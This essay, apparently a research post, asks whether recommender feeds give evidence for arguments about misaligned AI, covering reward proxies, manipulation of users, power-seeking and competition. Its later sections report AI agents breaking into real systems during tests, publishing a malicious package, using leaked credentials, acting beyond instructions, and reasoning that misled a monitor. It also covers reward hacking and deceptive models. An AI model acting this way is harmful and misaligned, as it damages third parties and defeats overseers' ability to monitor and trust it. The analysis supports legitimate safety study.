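| Influence | A system's reward depends on people's responses, so it can gain by fooling or changing those people | A feed learned to pick posts for their effect on users' later behaviour |
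| Power-seeking | Capable systems learn goals of their own, plan towards them in new situations and hide this from their developers | A feed pursued some end outside its task, or behaved well only under test |
| Competition | Developers know of serious flaws but release anyway, because waiting would let rivals get ahead | A company kept a harmful feed because of its rivals |

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) combines the proxy, influence and power-seeking arguments into one account of how RLHF could go wrong. Human feedback is an imperfect reward, and a system that understands how people grade it can exploit their blind spots. The system may also learn goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, then pursue them by acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Evidence from recommender feeds could support the claim about imperfect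 rewards without supporting the claim about acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

### Does pushing harder on engagement hurt people?

Ngo and colleagues call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's preferences. Recommender feeds provide good evidence of misspecified rewards. When YouTube's engineers trained its recommender for clicks, viewers hopped unhappily between videos. Twitter's ranking promoted political tweets that users said they did not want.

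The proxy argument also has to show that optimising a flawed target causes harm, and a flawed target can still do more good than no target. Suppose users value an unranked feed at 50, a feed mildly optimised for clicks at 60 and a strongly optimised one at 52. Someone who compares only the strongly optimised feed with the unranked one will find a gain of 2 and miss the loss of 8 from optimising too strongly. The Twitter audit also compared a ranked feed with an unranked one. Participants liked the ranked feed slightly more overall, which fits this invented example but also fits a ranking that helps a little and isn't over-optimised.

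Facebook's two-year experiment on removing clickbait penalties came closer to the right test. But Facebook measured activity, so the result shows that pursuing short-term engagement reduced long-term engagement, and doesn't establish whether users were worse off.

One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post proposed a very low standard, under which a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. The commenter had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, and thought YouTube might fail even this standard.

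The effects measured so far are modest, but this is limited reassurance about other systems, because a feed can do little except reorder posts. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system rewarded for making money on the stock market, which might earn the most through illegal manipulation and cause a crash. Even if the mismatch between reward and purpose were no greater than in a feed, the damage could be much larger.

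### Is the system at fault, or the company?

A critic can reply that the software works as its owner intends. The owner wants to sell advertising, and the feed keeps people watching advertisements, so the feed is aligned with its owner. Tristan Harris also emphasizes what companies choose to build. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalls seeing people make short autoplaying videos and says the concern is technology "designed for certain outcomes of usage". The court exhibits in which Instagram's managers set goals for teenagers' time support this view.

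The usual answer is that a feed that serves its owner but harms its users has still failed its users. That is right under Stray and colleagues' definition, which counts users and society as well as designers. But if the company got what it wanted, the remedy lies in law, competition or a different business model, and the case provides little evidence about whether developers can control what they train.

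One way to sort the cases is by what the company did once it knew about the recommender's effects. YouTube's team disliked the effects of training for clicks and changed the target, so the recommender had failed its owner as well as its viewers. A recommender that meets managers' goal for how much time teenagers spend on it has not failed its owner in this way. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" falls somewhere in between, because the company removed one harmful component from the ranking of civic and health posts while staff were still arguing about the rest.

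The test is imperfect, because press coverage may push a company to change a target it was happy with. Rohin Shah made this point against Harris, who had treated companies' changes as proof that the critics were right. Shah thought public pressure would explain the changes equally well, whether or not the problem was serious.

More capable systems could blur the distinction. In another of Ngo and colleagues' examples, an AI system rewarded for developing widely used software might design addictive interfaces or find ways to bias user feedback. The developer would have asked only for popularity, and training would have led the system to make the product addictive. With existing feeds, people in the company have mostly made that decision.

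### Did rivals force companies to keep flawed feeds?

Facebook adopted its interaction metric when users were commenting and sharing less, and kept it after an employee warned about controversial content. In the Forum discussion, one of the post's co-authors said the companies behaved as if they were in a life-and-death struggle with each other.

But a platform with no rivals would also earn more from longer sessions. Vendrov and Nixon gave another explanation, that better feeds were hard to build and no single firm had enough reason to pay for the research. Under all three explanations, a company would be slow to fix its feed. The competition argument needs a case where a company refused a fix that it would have made if its rivals had made it too. Meta's settlement with the states hints at this, since part of the payment depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations.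 Such a condition makes sense if a company loses less by holding back when its rivals do the same.

On the other side, recent decisions by OpenAI are some evidence that a developer in a fiercely competitive market can hold back a model it considers flawed. In August 2026 the company paused parts of its work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September until it had better safeguards, then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

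The pressure may still be real. OpenAI also wants compatible international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. A company that could slow down without putting itself at a disadvantage would have less need for others to agree to the same rules, though it might want common rules for other reasons.

### Why changed users are weak evidence of manipulation

A system trained on people's responses can do well by fooling people or by changing them. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the people judging it gave it high marks because it looked as if it was holding the ball. Clickbait gets clicks in a similar way. Publishers write the headlines, and the ranker merely promotes those that get clicks, but feeds are still decent evidence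 that training on quick reactions favours whatever looks good when people judge it.

Deployed recommenders are much weaker evidence that a system learned to change people. Suppose that after months on a ranked feed, users hold more extreme views and use the feed more. The system may have learned to manipulate them, or it may have simply optimised a proxy and changed them as a by-product.

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

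new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that the observation has a probability of 90% under learned manipulation and 75% under plain proxy optimisation. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. Someone who considered only these two explanations and gave manipulation a 10% chance beforehand started with odds of 1 to 9. The observation changes those odds to 1.2 to 9, or a chance of about 12%, which is a rise of less than two percentage points.

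Examples from more platforms add very little evidence, because if plain optimisation makes users more extreme on one platform, it will probably do so on the next. Multiplying by 1.2 for each of ten platforms would give a ratio of about 6.2 and raise the chance from 10% to 41%, but only if the ten cases were independent.

A clear failure to find the change would move the estimate further. With the same figures, that result has a probability of 10% under manipulation and 25% under plain optimisation. The ratio is 0.4, which cuts the chance of manipulation from 10% to about 4%.

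Comparing a recommender with a twin that is not rewarded for changing users would distinguish manipulation from plain optimisation much better, but no platform has published such a comparison. Suppose only the ordinary recommender gave up early clicks for later ones. If that result had a probability of 60% under manipulation and 5% under plain optimisation, the likelihood ratio would be 12, and the probability of manipulation would rise from 10% to 57%.

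The shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X would be unlikely if the ranking influenced no one, so it is good evidence of influence. But it does little to establish the reason for that influence.

### Why feeds say nothing about power-seeking

The power-seeking argument applies only to a system with what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness. Such a system can use facts about its situation, including that it is a machine learning system, how people train it and which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. It could then behave well most of the time and exploit flaws only where it predicted that nobody would notice.

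A conventional ranking model cannot open an account, copy itself or deceive its engineers, and nobody has reported a recommender trying to do anything comparable. This absence is about equally likely whether or not the power-seeking argument is true of more capable systems, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Sceptics therefore can't cite it as evidence against the argument, just as supporters can't cite addictive feeds as evidence for it.

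### Rohin Shah's objections and Vendrov's replies

Shah doubted that recommenders deserved AI safety researchers' attention, partly because the evidence of harm seemed thin. Vendrov and Nixon's paragraph on harms had four supporting links. Shah set aside two because they were news articles. Another was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, which if anything described people using Facebook to keep up their friendships. The last was about phones and mental capacity, and Shah asked why email could not be to blame.

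Shah also noted that critics blamed WhatsApp for mob violence, although it had no recommender. One alternative explanation was that people now see the worst behaviour from among hundreds of millions of opponents instead of thousands, and have not adjusted their intuitions. Shah concluded that nobody knew whether feeds were harmful, and wanted randomised trials and other data instead of speculation.

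Vendrov conceded that the evidence was weak. Later trials fall between the two positions. They show that rankings can change some political views and feelings, a possibility Shah had left open, but the effects are small and most of the broader harms on the original list remain unproven.

Shah next objected that without a specific problem to solve, nobody could tell whether a change to a feed would help or hurt. Vendrov answered that some changes would be hugely positive in most circumstances, even if feeds were causing no harm. Vendrov proposed training recommenders on users' considered judgements, letting users state their wishes in ordinary language, and opening recommenders to researchers. Such work would also teach people which ways of interacting with AI turn out well.

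Shah replied with stories in which each of these backfired. People might use a language interface to ask for proof that their political opponents were terrible, and become more polarised. Researchers with access to a recommender's workings might find gender bias, and the bad publicity might force the company to drop the recommender, leaving everyone without it. Shah also asked why altruistic outsiders should expect to do better than a company's own staff, unless the company's incentives conflicted with what was good for people.

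Later results support Shah's caution about predicting effects. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time at first but raised it later, and the feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced hostility but made the experience slightly worse. Both findings came from experiments, however. Uncertainty about whether a change helps is a good reason to test it on a few thousand people before releasing it to everyone, but a much weaker reason to avoid the research.

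Shah also argued that people who care mainly about AGI should work on whatever helps most with AGI, and that this was unlikely to be recommenders. Recommender work and some kinds of alignment research require overlapping skills, so being good at one would not usually be a reason to avoid the other. Vendrov and Nixon had argued that live feeds were more realistic than toy environments, but that advantage has shrunk because researchers can now test alignment methods on language-model agents that write software and use the internet.

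Shah and Vendrov disagreed most deeply about planning. For Shah, the core of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and plans in situations its developers have not seen, which recommenders do not do. Vendrov called this the real crux. A small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and Vendrov thought these could definitely carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. They also met new situations all the time, unlike programs in toy environments. Shah asked how Vendrov knew, since most reinforcement learning seemed to Shah to repeat what had worked in the past, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing systems, such as AlphaZero and AlphaStar.

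Public descriptions of deployed recommenders, such as YouTube's REINFORCE model, support Shah's objection. But a recommender can manipulate users without planning in Shah's sense. The simple learner in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation found its strategy by trial and error, with no model of the future. Shah's objection therefore rules out recommenders as evidence about power-seeking but does not weaken the argument about influence.

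### What language-model agents have now done

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, which an outside partner had built, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

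The dispute over whether a failure lies with the company or the system hardly arises here, because the developer did not want any of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case that did not depend on a faulty connection. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

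Anthropic first explained in July that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after finding a way to distinguish it from a less innocent one. Researchers can restart a language model from any point in a transcript, change the evidence it sees and observe what it does. If the model had made an honest mistake, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were also much more likely to recognise a real system when shown single outputs from the incident without the history.

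Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was reckless about harm. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Recommender research lacks discriminating tests like these. Nobody can rerun a person's last six months with a few posts changed, and few outsiders can rerun a platform's recommender.

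Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models that judged the setting fake were correct.

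The assessment bears on three of the arguments in different ways:

- **Proxy.** Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its reward. In a simulation of another attack, it broke into a copy of the AI platform Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is experimental evidence that habits learned from a faulty reward can spread to much more serious actions.
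- **Influence.** An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions in the PyPI incident. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The model had in effect misled its overseer, but biased reasoning did not become more common during training, so there is no sign that training rewarded this. As with feeds, the influence may have been a by-product.
- **Power-seeking.** To register an email address, Mythos 5 needed a phone number, so it tried credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It was seeking resources, but only to finish its assigned task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight.

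OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra adds a case of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found what it considered high levels of deception in the model, which would also go beyond what people had asked without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent, and NPR reports that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about an earlier model, has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded or rewarded, which is one part of the situational awareness that Ngo and colleagues described. OpenAI also warns in the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

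Both companies were assessing their own products. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript and has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents. The incidents were also rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It had run the tests without the safeguards that protect its released models.

### What feeds still add

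Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven test runs, while feeds reach billions of people, so researchers can detect effects too small to notice in any one person. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would not be noticeable in a single transcript, but it could matter in a close election if a ranking produced it across a country. If chatbots gradually change how people think, the effect may resemble this kind of small, widespread shift more than a break-in, and the methods for finding it will probably resemble the field experiments on feeds.

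Feeds also have a longer history than AI agents. Facebook could follow the effects of a ranking change for two years. Agents that can work alone for a day are too new to have been followed for that long, and developers replace their models so often that it may not be possible soon. Over the same years, publishers learned what each ranking rewarded and changed what they wrote. Businesses could adapt in a similar way as they start to write for AI agents that shop or search on people's behalf.

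The record of how recommender companies behave may be the most useful evidence for people who study AI developers. Leaked documents and court exhibits show employees identifying faults and arguing over which metrics a fix would hurt. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post expected that people who joined large platforms to improve users' lives would gradually start following the existing incentives, or come to believe that the existing metrics already measured whether users' lives were improving. AI companies employ many people who joined because they were worried about safety, and outsiders have seen much less of those companies' internal arguments.

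When Russell wrote *Human Compatible* in 2019, recommender feeds were among the few deployed systems that could illustrate a machine pursuing the wrong objective at people's expense. His example depended on the unproven claim that feeds had learned to make their users predictable. A writer who wants to warn about agents that exceed their instructions can now point to the package on PyPI, so the case for caution no longer depends on that claim.
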